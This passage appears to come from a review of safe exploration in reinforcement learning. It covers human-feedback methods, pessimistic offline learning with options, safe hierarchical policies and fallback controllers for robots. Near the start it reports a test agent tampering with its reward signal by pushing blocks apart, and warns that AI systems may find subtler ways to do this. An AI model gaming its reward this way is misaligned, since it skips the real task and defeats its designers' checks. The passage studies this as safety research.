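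Learning from human warnings depends on visible signs of danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where almost nothing separates a safe state from a broken cup. They suggest that such a robot might learn from dropping plastic cups. The person must also be able to recognise the danger, and Rahtz and colleagues expect this to become harder as AI systems find subtler ways to interfere with their own rewards.

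A second arena tested a simple kind of interference by making the agent's reward signal depend on the distance between two blocks. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and barely did the task. Only ReQueST's agent could collect the apples, although it touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

The contractors worked for 170 hours to provide this knowledge. The researchers describe the work as extremely monotonous, and some contractors reported mild motion sickness. On a physical machine, the contractors' mistakes would also have caused real accidents. Options might reduce this work, since a person could watch one imagined crossing and judge the whole state-option pair, but the world model would then have to stay accurate for the length of the option.

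### Learning only from records

An agent can also learn from a fixed set of records without acting, which is called offline reinforcement learning. Whoever made the records bore the consequences of any accidents in them. The main difficulty is that the agent can't test its conclusions. If an option appears only twice in the records and went well both times, its average result looks excellent, and the agent will choose it.

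Hu and Leung (2023), in *Provably (More) Sample-Efficient Offline RL with Options*, deal with this through pessimism, which means lowering the estimate for anything the records cover poorly. Their algorithm, PEVIO, works backwards from the last step of an episode and gives each state-option pair the value

Q(s,o) = U(s,o) + V(s,o) − Γ(s,o)

U is the average recorded reward while the option ran, V is the estimated value of the states where it ended, and Γ is the penalty. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, an episode has H steps, and the records contain the pair n times, the penalty is roughly H/√n, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

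Suppose an episode has ten steps. One option appears four times in the records with an average total of 9, and another appears 100 times with an average of 6. The penalties are 10/√4 = 5 and 10/√100 = 1, so the estimates are 4 and 5, and the agent picks the option with more records. An option with no records gets a penalty of 10 and a value of zero. The robot therefore takes a well-recorded road rather than an ice crossing that nobody has recorded.

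Hu and Leung proved that, with high probability, the agent's expected reward falls short of the best policy's by at most about

√( C × H³ × Z × N / K )

K is the number of recorded episodes. Z is the average number of times per episode that the best policy picks an option, and N is the number of state-option pairs it might use, counted separately for each time step. Z and N are both small when the policy needs only a few long options. The corresponding bound for an agent that chooses single steps replaces H³ZN with H⁵ times the number of states. In a world of 50 states with H = 100 steps per episode, Z = 5 and N = 20, that term is 5,000 times as large, so with equally good coverage the agent with options would need only 1/5,000 as many episodes for the same guarantee. However, the guarantee is relative to the best policy the options allow, so badly designed options can still leave the agent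 worse off.

C measures how well the records cover the best policy. If the best policy uses a certain pair in 10% of episodes and the recorded behaviour used it in 1%, C is at least 10, and the agent needs ten times as many episodes. If the pair never appears in the records, C is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Hu and Leung also proved that, in the worst case, the number of episodes any offline method needs grows in proportion to C.

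The records only have to cover the best policy, so they don't need to include any accidents. The robot can avoid the icy bridge just because it has no evidence that the bridge is good. For the same reason, it also avoids a dry bridge that is missing from the records, and it can't try that bridge to find out.

Pessimism protects less well against a rare danger on a familiar route. One crossing of the damp bridge in 1,000 fails, so there is a 37% chance that 1,000 recorded crossings include no accident. The penalty is large enough to allow for this only if it reflects the full range of possible rewards. If the designer leaves the −10,000 for an accident out of that range, the penalty will be far too small.

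An agent can learn from records of whole options, with the total reward and the final state, or from records of every primitive action. The first kind takes less storage and gives a tighter guarantee. The second lets the agent evaluate an option that nobody ever ran, as long as the records cover the steps the option would take. The robot could then estimate the value of a full crossing from other people's shorter trips onto the bridge, much as intra-option learning lets it use its own shorter trips.

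### When unsafe examples are rare or missing

People usually behave safely while being recorded, so recorded data contains few examples of harm. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning Through Hierarchical Policies* (Liu and Sun, 2022) uses a hierarchy to make better use of those examples. The upper level learns to choose target states that bring high reward and few unsafe actions as the lower level moves towards them. This can help because each upper-level choice covers many steps, so the share of choices that include an unsafe step is larger than the share of steps that are unsafe. Liu and Sun report that their agent chose safe actions in simulation and still performed well.

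Leaving unsafe examples out of the training data can make a hierarchical agent more dangerous. Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) showed this in *SAFER*, which is unrelated to the driving method of the same name. Their simulated robot arm had to lift objects out of containers without touching the sides, as in the board game *Operation*. The lower level learned from recordings to turn abstract codes into movements, and the upper level then learned which codes to pick for a new task. The upper level picks a new code at every step, so these skills are shorter than most options.

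Earlier methods of this kind, such as one called PARROT, only make good recorded actions more likely. They learn nothing about bad actions, and Slack and colleagues found that PARROT gave many unsafe actions a high probability. SAFER trains on both kinds of recording, making safe actions more likely and unsafe ones less likely. It also uses recent camera images to work out what is dangerous in the current task. The table gives the success rate and the number of violations in 50,000 steps of training on each new task:

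| Task | No recordings | PARROT | SAFER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0%; 2,045 | 0%; 6,332 | 21%; 610 |
| 2 | 0%; 876 | 13%; 307 | 87%; 51 |
| 3 | 0%; 1,055 | 26%; 13 | 89%; 10 |
| 4 | 0%; 2,736 | 16%; 541 | 28%; 455 |
| 5 | 0%; 2,188 | 34%; 2,414 | 54%; 1,707 |
| 6 | 2%; 756 | 6%; 932 | 83%; 7 |

SAFER had the fewest violations and the highest success rate on every task, although on tasks 3 and 4 the difference in violations was small compared with the variation between runs. On three of the six tasks, PARROT had more violations than an agent trained from scratch. Rahtz and colleagues could discard their unsafe recordings without losing safety because people judged the imagined behaviour. Slack and colleagues' agent needed examples of unsafe behaviour because it had no such human feedback. Those examples came from a scripted controller with added random noise in the simulator, and the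 table does not count the violations that occurred while producing them.

### Starting from a policy that is already safe

Records and simulators can also supply a cautious policy for the agent to fall back on. SOOPER, a method from Wendl and colleagues, hands control to such a policy when the predicted cost gets too high. The proof that it stays within its cost limit assumes gradual change at known rates, random disturbances that follow the same bell curve at each step and everywhere, an environment regular enough for the agent to generalise from limited data, and agent error margins that contain the truth. The most demanding assumption is that the cautious policy meets the cost limit in every world that fits the agent's initial knowledge. Someone therefore has to know enough about the real world to rule out the worlds in which the policy would fail.

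Wendl and colleagues also proved a limit on the total reward the agent loses while it learns. If the agent's models improve quickly enough, this limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so it is about ten times as high for 100 times as many episodes. The guarantee for ActSafe, the earlier method from As and colleagues, covers only the reward at the end of training, so its agent may earn little reward until then.

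SOOPER's agent earns a bonus for visiting places where its models are uncertain, even if it expects little reward there. What it learns makes its cost predictions less pessimistic, so the cautious policy takes over less often. This partly solves the problem that an overcautious agent never collects the evidence that would correct it, because SOOPER's agent collects that evidence while the cautious policy can still take over.

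The researchers ran SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice as much reward as the cautious policy, and its average harm stayed within the set limit throughout. This average doesn't show that the car never touched a tyre, but the result is direct evidence that a real machine can improve at its task without exceeding a set level of harm. In a further experiment, the cautious policy came from recorded drives of the real car, so whoever made those recordings took the risk of finding the danger.

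SOOPER's agent chooses primitive actions. In practice it also uses neural networks, whose error margins lack the guarantee that the proof requires. Wendl and colleagues leave open the case of an agent that learns in one continuous run without resets, such as a robot that can slide into the river.

### Physical machines and what their training leaves out

Hierarchical agents that control physical machines usually learn in simulation, at least at the upper level, so counts of the harm they cause while learning on real machines are hard to find. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), the upper level chooses where a robot should touch an object, and a conventional controller carries out the movement. The upper level trains in a simulator that reduces the robot's hand to a single springy point. In *Efficient Navigation Among Movable Obstacles using a Mobile Manipulator* (2025), a robot pushes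 obstacles out of its way. Both levels trained in 1,024 parallel simulations, where the upper level lost reward for hitting fixed structures. Confining collisions to simulation is a sensible way to avoid damage, but it doesn't show how much harm these agents would cause if they learned in the real world.

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking and running robots with a recovery controller that took over whenever a robot left a safe region around its upright pose. These robots fell 21 to 255 times less often than robots trained without the controller, and earned at least as much reward. But these figures leave out any falls during the controller's own training. The same controller could protect many later robots, so any such falls would be fewer per robot.

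Daneshmand and colleagues' main contribution is a way for a robot to learn from a run that it only partly controlled. The usual update treats every action as the policy's own, so the policy gets credit or blame for what the recovery controller did. *SafeExplorer* adjusts the policy only for the actions it selected, but counts the reward from the whole run. The researchers proved that this gives the correct direction of improvement for the robot and controller together. The result extends the option-critic's method for training options to cases where a fixed outside controller handles some of the states.

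The way the safe policy takes over also affects learning. In a test with a pole on a cart, *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) compared abrupt takeovers with gradual blending of the safe policy and the learning policy. Abrupt takeovers became less frequent at first, but then the agent stopped improving and the safe policy had to keep taking over. With blending, the agent relied on the safe policy less and less. The difference was greatest when the task pulled the cart away from where the safe policy would keep it.

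Another approach is to limit the damage when a machine falls. *SafeFall* (2025) gives a humanoid robot a predictor that detects when a fall has become unavoidable, and a separate policy that then takes over to protect the robot as it goes down. The researchers tested it on full-size humanoids. It doesn't teach the robot which behaviours lead to falls, but limiting the damage makes it more practical to learn from them.
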